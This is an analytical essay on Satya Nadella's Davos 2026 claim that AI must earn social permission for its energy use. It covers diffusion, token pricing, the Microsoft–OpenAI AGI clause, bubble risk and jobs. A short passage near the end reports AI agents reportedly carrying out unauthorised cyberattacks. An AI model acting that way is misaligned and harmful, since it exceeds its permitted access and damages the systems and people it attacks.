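# Satya Nadella at Davos 2026: AI must earn social permission

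## Nadella's position before Davos, and the terms of the argument

On 20 January 2026, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI companies would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy unless their output improved people's lives (PC Gamer, *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI*, 2026). Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock and was then the forum's interim co-chair, interviewed him. Angelo's (2026) Fortune report on the session focused on a possible AI bubble, which Nadella had seldom discussed. He had already said a good deal about energy and public consent, much of it in nearly the same words.

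### Microsoft's business and Nadella's vocabulary

Nadella has led Microsoft since February 2014. The company still sells Windows and Office, but the most relevant business here is Azure, its cloud service, which rents customers computing and storage in Microsoft's data centres. Companies that do this on a very large scale are known in the industry as hyperscalers. Microsoft also sells Copilot, a family of AI assistants for office work and programming. In February 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, put Microsoft's yearly AI revenue at $13 billion.

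Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It has invested more than $13 billion since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 it held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft therefore earns money when people use AI, more or less regardless of who built the model, so Nadella has a commercial interest in arguing that use matters more than model performance.

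A token is the small unit of text or data that a model reads and produces, and suppliers price AI by the token. Nadella calls a data centre that turns electricity and chips into AI output a token factory, and he measures its efficiency in tokens per dollar per watt. In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him again, this time with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Nadella told them that better software alone had raised that efficiency fivefold or tenfold for a given family of OpenAI models, and perhaps fortyfold in some cases.

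Nadella's argument rests mostly on two further terms, capability and diffusion. Capability is what a model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular, productive use. In *Satya Nadella*, a 2022 podcast episode, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, drew out the source of the second idea. Nadella had studied a Dartmouth economist's work on the Industrial Revolution and concluded that countries got ahead by importing new technology and using it intensively. His favourite illustration of why this takes time is the corporate forecast. Before the PC, a multinational produced one by circulating faxes and internal memos, perhaps in time for the next quarter. Emailed spreadsheets changed the whole process. He expects AI to bring growth only once offices have rebuilt their work in a similar way.

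Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions differ, which causes a good part of the dispute over Nadella's views.

### From a licence to operate to permission to use energy

The phrase "social licence to operate" came from mining. Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome, is usually credited with coining it in 1997. The people who live around a mine grant the social licence informally, by tolerating the operation, whereas a government grants a mining permit in writing, under a law that fixes the conditions. No document records the residents' consent, so a company may learn that they have withdrawn it only when protesters block the road, and it cannot appeal to a court. In 1989, sabotage by local landowners closed the Panguna copper mine on Bougainville, even though the government of Papua New Guinea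 had authorised the mine and owned part of it.

Nadella was using the phrase by February 2020, when Andrew Nusca interviewed him for Fortune (*The Conversation*, 2020). He said that making a small business more productive or a large company's employees more competitive "gives me license to operate" anywhere in the world. In the 2022 episode with Smith, he traced the idea to his upbringing in India rather than to mining. He was the son of a senior civil servant in a country that a multinational, the East India Company, had once colonised. Officials there learned to distrust foreign firms, and he concluded that a company must be able to face such sceptics and prove that it creates "local surplus", by which he means economic gain for a technology's users and not only its makers. The proof he had in mind was more productive small businesses, local firms that can compete abroad, a more efficient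 public sector, and better results in health and education.

No available source shows that Nadella drew on the mining idea. The phrase had entered general business language well before 2020, and he most likely picked it up there. His version still shares the mining idea's central feature, that the people affected decide and legal compliance is not enough.

Nadella brought energy into the argument later. In 2022 he had presented software as an answer to the energy problem, because it would make factories and power use more efficient without consuming more energy itself. By 2025 the data centres behind AI had made that claim hard to maintain. He first used "social permission" that year to talk about harm. In the February interview with Patel, he said a company could not release something dangerous because the public would not stand for it. In June, at an event run by the start-up investor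 Y Combinator, he applied the phrase to electricity. In a clip he posted on LinkedIn, he said that "if you're going to use energy, you better have social permission to use energy", and that countries and communities would measure the surplus. In July he wrote in *Recommitting to our why, what, and how*, a memo to staff that dealt first with recent layoffs, that the success of the world around Microsoft was how the company earned "our social permission to operate". In December, according to *Microsoft’s Nadella* (2025), a Politico report, he told Mathias Döpfner, the head of the media group Axel Springer, that the industry "needs to earn the social permission to consume energy". He conceded in the same interview that data centres were putting a lot of pressure on the grid.

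In 2020 the claim was that one company needed the goodwill of the places where it did business. By the end of 2025 it was that a whole industry needed the public's consent to draw on a shared resource. It is much less clear who could withhold that consent, because no body speaks for the public at large in the way a town can when it refuses a data centre.

### "Looking Ahead to 2026"

In late December 2025, Nadella started a personal blog, sn scratchpad, with an essay called "Looking Ahead to 2026". Business Chief's *Why Satya Nadella Wants a Rethink on How We Discuss AI* quotes his prediction that 2026 would be a pivotal year for AI. Most press attention went to his wish, as TechSpot reported, to get past the argument over "slop vs sophistication". "Slop" is the common insult for low-quality AI output.

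The essay's argument about a "model overhang" is more relevant to Davos. According to Storyboard18, Nadella meant that the capabilities of AI systems were advancing faster than their effect on the real world or, in his own vocabulary, that capability had outrun diffusion. His remedy was to move "from models to systems". He had told Patel and Dylan Patel in November that, as well as a call to a model, a working application needs storage, databases, an identity for each AI agent and a way to monitor the agents, all of which Azure sells.

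Another explanation for the overhang is that the models are not yet good enough. Dwarkesh Patel had made this point to Nadella in February, saying that AI was already so cheap that his own use of it was limited by how smart it was. In November he added that the software built around a model should matter less as the model improves. Nadella accepted part of this. He spoke of the "jaggedness" of current AI, which does well at one task and badly at the next, and said that the surrounding software exists partly to deal with it. If that is right, some of the apparent gap between what AI can do and how much it is used comes from weaknesses in the models that ordinary tests do not pick up.

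Nadella's warning at Davos was a prepared position, and the essay also contained a short version of it. *Microsoft CEO*, a summary of the post, gives the sentence in which he makes "societal permission" for AI depend on its real-world impact. He published the essay about three weeks before he sat down with Fink, and the energy version of the warning was by then at least seven months old.

### Growth as the benchmark

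People remember Nadella's February 2025 interview with Patel for his dismissal of AGI announcements and his proposal that 10% economic growth was the real test. The transcript confirms both. When Patel asked what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold, Nadella replied that GDP growth had to come first. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said, and the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". Just before that he had run through 10%, 7% and then 5% after inflation for the developed world, so the 10% is best read as an order of magnitude. Having warned that he was no economist, he also said mistakenly that rich countries were growing at 2%, or not at all after inflation. The usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation. He took the same line at an investors' meeting in March, where he wanted global economic growth to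 be the measure of AI's success, according to the summary in Madrona's *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet*.

Patel pointed out that growth of 10% would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion, and asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion if Nadella expected that. Nadella answered that supply may exceed demand for a while but cannot stay far ahead of it, and that he tracked revenue from customers' use of models as a check. Patel then argued that the growth benchmark was no real alternative to AGI. The world's wages total around $60 trillion, so gains of tens of trillions would require machines to do a very large share of human work. Nadella did not dispute the arithmetic. He said that a democracy could not remain stable if capital earned a return and labour did not, and that this would limit how far anyone could deploy such systems.

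Another weakness of the benchmark is that it measures diffusion, while most definitions of AGI concern capability. By November 2025 Nadella was telling Patel that the Industrial Revolution had produced growth only after some 70 years of diffusion, and that he would be glad if AI compressed that to 20 or 25 years. On that timetable, a machine could match people at most intellectual work for many years before the growth figures showed it. Slow growth is therefore poor evidence about whether AGI exists, though it is good evidence that AI has not yet benefited the wider economy.

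### The AGI clause

Nadella also had a commercial reason to dislike self-declared milestones. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added the condition that OpenAI's systems be able to generate the maximum profits due to its early investors, about $100 billion.

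Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune noted that Microsoft reportedly worried it might do so too early. Nadella's remark about "self-claiming" dates from that period. He said "us", so he was speaking of the industry in general, but OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, was the company best placed to make such a claim, and doing so would have seriously harmed Microsoft.

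The agreement of 28 October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and it made the consequences of a declaration milder. Under the terms that OpenAI published, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to outside developers would both last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could now also pursue AGI on its own.

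The panel's role lasted six months. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April Microsoft announced a revision under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both took the new wording to mean that the clause no longer applied. That is an inference, since neither company explicitly announced a repeal, but with fixed dates for both the payments and the licence, a declaration of AGI would have little left to trigger.

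### Did he disbelieve in AGI?

The claim that Nadella dismissed AGI comes partly from the podcast's show notes for the February interview, which list "why he doesn't believe in AGI" as a topic. That wording is Patel's, not Nadella's. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* reported the same conversation more narrowly, as a rejection of milestones that companies award themselves.

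At the end of that interview, Patel asked Nadella whether there would ever be a machine that automates all cognitive labour, meaning anything a person can do on a computer. Nadella objected to the definition, saying that cognitive labour keeps changing. If an agent sorts his email, he moves on to reviewing the three drafts that matter. Patel asked whether AI would get to that second task too. "It may," Nadella replied, but then there would be a third. Patel brought up horses, which still have their uses but no longer have millions of jobs. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of work for only about 200 years and could come to value other things. That reply addresses human worth but largely leaves unanswered the economic question of whether anyone would pay for the third task.

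Nadella's other remarks on AGI are mixed. On 28 October 2025, the day of the new OpenAI agreement, he called the term "nonsensical", according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), a machine-written summary and so weaker evidence than a transcript. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel that he viewed AI as a tool, a "cognitive amplifier", borrowing the computer scientist Raj Reddy's phrase. Yet he also described agents that would be "completely autonomous", and said that Microsoft was building a "superintelligence team" to prepare for the five to eight breakthroughs still needed. When Patel suggested that he probably thought the AGI believers were right in the long run, Nadella didn't object or explicitly agree, and talked about research budgets instead.

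The narrower reading, that Nadella rejected self-declared milestones, fits these texts better, though he also doubted that AI would ever leave human minds without work. He did not deny that machines might come to outperform people at most of the work the economy now pays for, which is all that OpenAI's charter requires for AGI. He expected mostly outside constraints to hold such machines back. In February 2025 he said that alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend, had to work and be verifiable. But he thought the courts would intervene before any machine ran out of control, because no society would let a person escape liability by saying "AI did that".

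## What he argued at Davos in January 2026

At Davos, Nadella described public tolerance to Larry Fink as an outside constraint on AI. Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026) includes a transcript of the half-hour session. He said people were admiring AI "in its abstract form or as technology" when they should have been using it to change outcomes for people, communities and industries. Producing tokens takes scarce energy, and he argued that the public will accept this energy use only if the tokens improve health, education, public-sector efficiency and the competitiveness of private firms, "small and large". He said "diffusion is everything" because those gains come from using AI.

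Nadella gave too little support for his claim that AI needs public permission because it uses scarce energy. Aluminium smelters also use a great deal of electricity, but usually they only have to pay for it, and nobody asks them to show that they improve education. AI may be different because its demand for power is growing quickly on shared grids, so neighbours notice the drawbacks before any benefit. He also stated only a necessary condition for permission, so a town could still refuse a nearby data centre even if AI sped up medical research across the world.

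Later versions of the line tend to omit the part about energy. The headline of *Quote of the day by Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), published by TechRadar in October, quotes only his warning that "we'll quickly lose social permission". The summary above the Digital Watch transcript puts another "social permission" sentence in quotation marks, although he did not say it.

AGI did not come up in Nadella's session with Fink. The closest he came was saying that developers could now hand an entire project to "complete autonomous agents", although these still had some way to go before they stayed coherent over long periods. He thought it a mistake to see them as "outside of the realm of human agency". Other speakers at the forum did discuss AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it was still five to ten years away, according to Quartz's *The AI race looked physical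 and political in Davos* (2026).

### Whether surplus means fewer workers

Fink told Nadella that calculations which used to take BlackRock 12 hours now took minutes. He credited "the technology and AI", so some of the speedup may have come from ordinary computing. Nadella answered that if firms and countries could use tokens to raise productivity in this way, there would be "surplus everywhere". "Surplus could be scary, too," Fink said. "Does surplus mean fewer workers?"

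Nadella never answered Fink's question about the workers. Fink had made it easy to avoid by going straight on to a second question, about how AI spreads between companies and countries. Nadella called this "the real question" and talked about diffusion.

A few minutes earlier, he had offered something like an answer. In the early 1980s, he said, it would have sounded absurd to predict that four billion people would wake up every morning and start typing, because offices already had typists. Then computers created a new class of knowledge work. This is a fair example of a technology creating work that nobody predicted, but typing pools disappeared as typing became universal. A programmer who hears that everyone will soon produce software might reasonably wonder whether she will get the new kind of work or see her job disappear as the typing pool did.

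Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both indicated at Davos that they could see early signs of AI taking over junior roles in their own companies, as Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI needs to prove its worth* (2026) reported. Nadella had already raised the subject nine years earlier, when Murray (2017), writing for Fortune from Davos, quoted him on "the real issue of equitable distribution of that surplus". He wanted a "new social contract" in which the returns to capital and to labour rose together. In 2026 he again wanted the benefits to be "much more evenly spread", but he was now talking about industries and countries, and a country can gain a large surplus while most of its workers get little of it.

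### How he expected AI to spread

On the supply side, Nadella wanted token factories everywhere, connected to the public electricity grid and the telephone network like any other part of the economy. Private companies such as Microsoft would pay for the data centres wherever governments made investment attractive, and he said half of Microsoft's capital spending was outside the United States. But governments drive the development of the grid in most countries, so his plan depends on public money as well as public tolerance. Some data centres get round a weak grid by generating their own power on site, known as going "behind the meter". Nadella accepted that this helped a little but did not think it could scale in the long run.

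On demand, he told Fink that diffusion correlates very strongly with "one thing alone", which is how many people have the skills to use the technology. When he was growing up in India, learning Excel or Word could get a person a job. Smartphones reached far more people but mostly gave them things to watch and buy, and he wanted AI to work more like Excel. PC Gamer pointed out that he did not define "AI skills".

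Nadella said companies need more than skills. Managers must first accept that the work itself has to change, then learn the tools by using them, including how to set limits on them, and then give the models the company's own data. Much of what a firm knows is tacit, held in people's habits and conversations rather than in files, and a model without that context is not much use. His example was his own preparation for Davos, where he had about 50 meetings. Staff in the field used to write notes for each meeting, and headquarters would refine them. Now he asks Copilot for a brief on the person he is meeting and shares it with colleagues in every department. Information that used to move up through the hierarchy now reaches everyone at once, so the hierarchy may need redesigning.

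This also explained, in his view, why so many companies had gained little from their spending. "You have to do the hard work," he said, and the differences between firms would depend on "leadership will". In *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet*, Angelo (2026) discussed Nadella's call for companies to change their workflows alongside a survey of chief executives by the accountancy firm PwC, in which 56% reported getting nothing out of AI. Nadella thought small firms would find the change easier, since they can organise themselves around the tools from the start. Large firms, he said, have the data and the customer relationships but risk getting "schooled by someone small".

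He applied the same idea to countries in a second Davos session, with the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. He said the real divide was between countries with strong leadership and those without it, not between the global north and south. TelecomLive's *Don’t focus on the AI race, says former UK PM Rishi Sunak* reports that he gave the United Arab Emirates as his example. The UAE has decisive government, but it also has abundant energy and capital, both of which he had told Fink were necessary, so it is hard to tell how much the leadership contributed. There is also a problem with explaining results by will, because if every disappointing project is blamed on managers' lack of commitment, none can count against the technology.

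Nadella gave the example of a farmer in rural India who, in early 2023, used a chatbot built on an early GPT model to ask in a local language about farm subsidies he had heard of, and then had it complete a form for him. The example shows that someone far from Silicon Valley could get practical help from AI, but Nadella himself called it a demo. Under his own distinction between capability and diffusion, it is evidence of capability. Diffusion would mean that millions of farmers were doing this three years later, and he gave no figures on that.

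The other was a doctor who spends more time with patients because AI transcribes the consultation, updates the medical record and enters the billing code. Nadella said that the insurer, the hospital and the patient would all benefit. PC Gamer cited a study in which medical professionals reported great benefits from AI note-taking, but its writer worried about software listening for reasons to rebill a preventive visit as a more expensive diagnostic one. That is a good objection to the billing part of the example, because a more expensive code moves money from the insurer or the patient to the hospital, though all three can still benefit from the time saved on notes.

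### What Comin's research supports

Diego Comin, an economist at Dartmouth, inspired Nadella's interest in diffusion. In another interview at Davos, with the podcast All-In, Nadella cited Comin's research on how countries gained from technology they had imported.

The research mostly supports Nadella's argument. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country eventually uses it. The gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries has narrowed, while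 the gap in intensity of use has widened. In their model, these two changes together account for 80% of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

So use matters a great deal, as Nadella says. But the same finding weakens his answer to Fink, who asked whether AI would leave much of the world behind. Nadella replied that models and their outputs are "pretty much available everywhere", which was not true of the PC or the early smartphone. His answer concerns how soon a technology arrives, and for two centuries earlier arrival has not stopped incomes from diverging. Figures that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave at Davos suggest a similar pattern for AI, with usage at 25% in the global north and 14% in the south, according to GZERO Media (2026).

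The 80% also comes from a model, and intensive use is partly a result of other things, such as schooling, savings and reliable electricity. A government that bought AI subscriptions for everyone might not get the growth that accompanied intensive use in the past.

### The bubble test

Fink raised the possibility of a bubble and said that the companies or countries that spread AI fastest would be "the ultimate winners, not the technology creator". Nadella replied that AI would be a bubble "by definition" if its benefits did not spread, and that a "telltale sign" would be "if all we're talking about are the tech firms". He said a better sign would be a successful drug that reached the market sooner because AI had sped up its clinical trials. He said that such things were already happening, but named no drug. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya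 Nadella warns* (2026), a Financial Times report, led with the warning, though Nadella also said he was confident that the benefits would spread. He conceded that, for now, the growth visible in rich countries came more from capital spending, which is close to the telltale sign he had described.

A bubble usually means a price that later earnings cannot justify, so widespread benefits do not settle whether investors paid too much. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850, while the trains kept running. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two American telecoms companies with huge fibre networks, went bankrupt in 2002, and their cables later filled with other companies' internet traffic. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, cited the same cases at Davos to defend spending on AI. "We don't regret railroads, telecom fiber," he said, as Quartz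 reported. Many of the people who bought the shares did regret it, even though passengers benefited from the railways.

Nadella's figures show how users could do well while suppliers lose money. He told Fink that the price of a token halves every three months, which would bring it down to a sixteenth in a year. A supplier would then have to sell sixteen times as many tokens to keep its revenue level. Even if sales grew tenfold, which would be unusually fast diffusion, revenue would fall by more than a third. The supplier's costs would also be falling, but it would still be paying for chips it had bought at last year's prices.

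If AI companies mostly sell to each other, and no hospital or manufacturer ever finds the product worth paying for, the money eventually runs out. Failing the test would therefore be a very bad sign for investors, but a pass would be little evidence of whether they had paid too much. Fink seemed to allow for this when he told Bloomberg TV that he sincerely believed there was no bubble but expected "some big failures". Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates had warned in 2025 that many AI investments would be "dead ends", according to Windows Central. Both men could be right even if AI spreads as widely as Nadella hopes.

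### Tokens per dollar per watt

Nadella wanted every country's tokens per dollar per watt to keep improving. The phrase is probably best read as two measures, tokens per dollar and tokens per watt, both of which should rise. As a single unit, it counts power twice, because the dollars already include the electricity bill. Measuring watts separately makes sense if power is limited as well as expensive, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said at Davos that "there is a power shortage". A data centre with a fixed grid connection needs as many tokens as possible from each watt, whatever the price of electricity.

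He then claimed that GDP growth "in any place will be directly correlated" with this efficiency. He reasoned that tokens are a new commodity, that every economy's job is to turn them into growth, and that a cheaper commodity is better. He offered no data, but he said the claim followed only "if you buy my entire argument".

There are reasons to doubt this part of his argument. Tokens can be sent over a network, so a company in a country with expensive electricity can buy them from a data centre in a country with cheap electricity. Nadella had relied on this when he said that models were available almost everywhere. Distance adds some delay, and laws may require certain data to stay in the country, but neither ties a country's growth closely to its own power costs. He had also just explained that firms were slow to benefit because reorganising work is difficult. If that is the bottleneck,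 cheaper tokens will not do much for growth until firms reorganise.

His figure for prices is better supported. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of performance equal to that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, halving roughly every three months. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Nadella's sixteenfold is towards the low end of that range.

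These figures are for the price of matching an older model. New models often cost as much as the ones they replace. Anthropic charged the same $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its mid-range Sonnet models from March 2024 to September 2025, though the models improved a great deal. Newer models also tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so one task can use many more tokens. A company that always buys the latest model may see no drop in its bill.

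With token prices halving every three months, the price of electricity may matter little to the price of a token. If electricity makes up 10% of a token's cost, tripling the price of power would raise the total cost by 20%, and the general decline would cancel that increase in about 24 days. The 10% is an assumption, but even if electricity were the entire cost, the decline would cancel a tripling in less than five months.

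A competitor with cheap power benefits from the same decline, so the data centre with expensive power remains 20% more expensive to run than its rival. Better efficiency makes AI cheaper, but it doesn't necessarily make the public more willing to accept it, because the neighbours and the grid have to deal with total electricity consumption. If each token takes a fifth of the electricity but people use ten times as many, that total doubles.

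### Europe and the sovereignty of firms

Fink asked what Nadella would tell Europe, which has to import most of its energy. Nadella said that Europe should invest in "having the energy and the tokens here", but did not say where the energy would come from. He argued that European companies have prospered by selling to the whole world, and praised the *Mittelstand*, Germany's mid-sized industrial firms, whose equipment he sees when he visits an American dentist. He said European companies should worry less about keeping European data in Europe and more about getting access to data from everywhere else.

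Nadella was concerned with the sovereignty of the firm. He argued that a company that cannot put its tacit knowledge into the weights of a model it controls (the numbers the model learns in training) is "leaking enterprise value" to whoever owns the model. He expected there to be many models, with no single one dominant. A company would combine several of them, feed them its own data, and use their outputs to train a smaller model of its own, a technique called distillation. He called the data centre's location "the least important thing", since customers could encrypt their data and hold the keys.

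This is sensible advice about the risk that a supplier will absorb what makes a company distinctive, but European governments mostly worry about American authorities getting access to data. heise online's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* noted that Microsoft is subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies in some circumstances. Owning a model's weights gives little protection against such demands if the weights sit on an American company's servers. Microsoft's policy also treats location as more important than Nadella did on stage. The company promises European customers that their data will stay within an EU boundary, and it deposits source code in Switzerland.

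### Microsoft's interest, and how the press took it

Much of the press treated Nadella's remarks as a sales pitch. PC Gamer worried that so many uses of AI amounted to transcribing audio, summarising text and fetching bits of code, which seemed a weak reason to reorganise society. Windows Central recalled that people had nicknamed his company "Microslop" in response to his request, a few weeks earlier, to move past the argument about "slop". Quartz was more interested in the change of tone. For two years the industry had told society to reorganise itself around AI because AI was inevitable, and now Nadella was saying that it "must earn its place on the grid".

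heise online thought it unsurprising that he should argue so strongly for AI, given that it is Microsoft's biggest bet on the future. The point applies to nearly everything he recommended, and not only to diffusion. A world of many models suits a company that rents out the machines they run on, and a firm that wants to build its own model will need somewhere to train it. Fink was not a neutral interviewer either. Nadella referred on stage to "the investments the two firms are doing around the world" in AI supply, and mentioned that Microsoft and BlackRock were each other's clients.

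Microsoft's commercial interest does not make Nadella wrong. Comin's results do not depend on Azure's sales, and the price of tokens has fallen. Because of its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft would also have profited from the opposite argument, that AGI was close and worth almost any amount of electricity. The commercial interest is more useful for identifying what the conversation left out. Nadella told Fink that "every firm has to start by using it", but neither man considered whether some firms might try AI properly, find that it did not help, and be right to stop.

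## What he said from June to December 2026 on jobs, AGI and alignment

In early June, Nadella discussed permission and jobs together, which he had avoided doing with Fink. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed him just after the keynote at Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. In *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Thompson asked why Microsoft didn't simply pay a dividend to people living near its data centres. Nadella said he was open to all ideas, and that the underlying question was how the industry gets permission to build on this scale. He had doubts about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he wanted people to have "real dignity in their work". When Thompson raised the industry's message that people would lose their jobs, Nadella said, "Yeah, that's the problem,"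 and asked, "if you're not creating opportunity, why would anybody want you to succeed?"

At Davos, Nadella said the public should get better health care, education and public services, and more competitive firms, in return for the energy AI uses. He did not include jobs among these benefits.

### Token capital and the comparison with globalisation

On 14 June Nadella published an essay on his blog that opens "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". The frontier means the most capable models, and the ecosystem means everyone who builds on or around them. He expected every firm to have both human capital, which is what its people know and can do, and token capital, which is the AI capability it owns.

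The term "token capital" is a little confusing, because companies buy tokens and use them up, like electricity. Nadella had told Thompson that token capital was "not a bunch of API calls", meaning requests to somebody else's model, and that it included weights the firm owned. He had recommended the same thing at Davos, where he called it firm sovereignty.

He now explained more fully how a firm would build it, with what he called a hill-climbing machine. The firm first writes private tests, known as evals, that define good output for its own work. It then builds a training environment from records of how that work gets done and compares several models on the tests. It tunes the ones that do well and uses each failure to improve the tests. Nadella thought the tests might be the most important intellectual property a firm creates. That makes sense, since a firm can reuse a good test on the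 next model when a tuned one goes out of date, which can happen within months.

Microsoft sells tools for carrying out Nadella's plan. Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, pointed out that the plan would conveniently make firms depend on companies like Microsoft, which had just launched its own business models under the "hill climbing" name. When Thompson suggested that such deep customisation was possible only with Microsoft's MAI models, Nadella agreed, but said customers could also tune an open model elsewhere and use it in Copilot. Ojha, in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, also complained about self-interest but thought Nadella was probably right.

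In the political part of the essay, he went further than he had with Fink. According to Business Today (2026), he compared AI with the first wave of globalisation, when outsourcing improved aggregate economic figures but hollowed out industrial ecosystems, with lasting social and political consequences. He feared AI would do the same if most of the value went to a few models. He wrote, "There is no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries."

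This counts against the benchmark he proposed in February 2025, which was to judge AI by whether the world economy grew at 10%. If outsourcing could raise growth and still do lasting political damage, so could AI, and it might not earn social permission even if the economy grew at 10%.

The comparison with globalisation is weaker as support for his remedy, token capital, because token capital protects firms. Globalisation hurt factory workers and their towns, while many of the firms that outsourced did well. An insurer that trains an excellent model on its own claims keeps its know-how from OpenAI, but it may also need fewer people to handle claims. The essay has a good answer for a chief executive who fears losing the business to an AI company, but much less for the employee Fink had asked about.

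### Social permission and white-collar jobs

In an interview published by the Wall Street Journal about a week later, Nadella criticised the way his industry talks. He said it can't tell people that "all white-collar jobs are gone" and then add that AI could be a weapon and that data centres will use all the power (Bellamy, 2026, *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI being bad*). On 22 June, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (Revell, 2026) reported that Nadella now wanted AI companies to earn "social permission" on jobs too, and that he thought the public would not tolerate a story about eliminating jobs.

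He also warned about concentration, with a few firms "eating up the economy" (Okemwa, 2026, *Satya Nadella says AI should benefit everyone*). The headline of Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) named the firms as OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, so some of the value those firms captured would go to his own shareholders. Nadella had told Thompson that every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well.

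Bellamy objected that AI companies had begun to be honest about the harm their products might do, and that Nadella wanted them to stop because it was bad for business. The quotation allows that reading, because Nadella talked about what companies can't say and did not say that the forecasts about white-collar work were wrong. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had made one such forecast. By Bellamy's account, he had recently claimed that AI was close to performing most professional tasks. The Stratechery interview supports a kinder reading, since Nadella said there that the industry had to create opportunity and then "live up to it". But if Suleyman's forecast is correct, describing it more tactfully won't prevent the job losses.

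Microsoft had also been cutting jobs. It announced about 6,000 cuts in May 2025 and about 9,000 more that July, which is why Nadella's memo to staff that month dealt with layoffs before "social permission". The company's annual reports list 228,000 employees in both June 2024 and June 2025, so it was also hiring on a large scale. These figures don't show how many of the jobs were lost to AI. Still, people who had just lost their jobs at a very profitable company had reason to doubt its chief executive when he talked about dignity in work.

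### Pacing

In a September essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei argued that AI capabilities were improving too quickly for work on preventing the risks to keep up. According to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, his reasons included recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors, and an incident in which AI agents reportedly carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

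Nadella replied on X on 13 September that AI was not worth pursuing unless it was "helping humanity and under human control". He welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right as the design goal" and supported embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the AI companies. Most of his other points came from Davos and the June essay: broad diffusion, open and closed models side by side, and firms keeping their knowledge in weights they control. He added that a "handful of entities" must not control the governance of AI either.

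At Davos, Nadella had asked only that AI be useful. In September he added a second condition, human control, which applies to a model before anyone uses it. He did not say how much slower development should be or who should decide, and the post did not commit Microsoft to delaying a model. It did promise a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reported that the draft ranks human control above capability and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training.

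Pacing was also fairly easy for Nadella to support. If AI capability is already ahead of diffusion, as he had been saying since December 2025, then firms have years of work to do with existing models, and slower frontier development hurts the economy less than it seems to. He never quite made that argument, but it explains how he could welcome a slowdown without retracting anything he had said at Davos. Microsoft also had less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI. In November he said it could follow behind the frontier with far less computing power, so a slowdown by the leaders wouldn't hurt it much.

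### Bugs that stop a release

In an All-In podcast interview two days after the post, Nadella was asked whether the industry needed to slow down. 林 (2026) published a Chinese translation of the interview in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*. Nadella again began with diffusion, then compared the labs' difficulties with his early years as an engineer. Engineers have to learn which bugs can wait, but when a database that processes transactions has a bug that loses data, they have to stop and fix it. He thought some AI labs had found a bug of this kind and were right to hold back releases until they had dealt with it.

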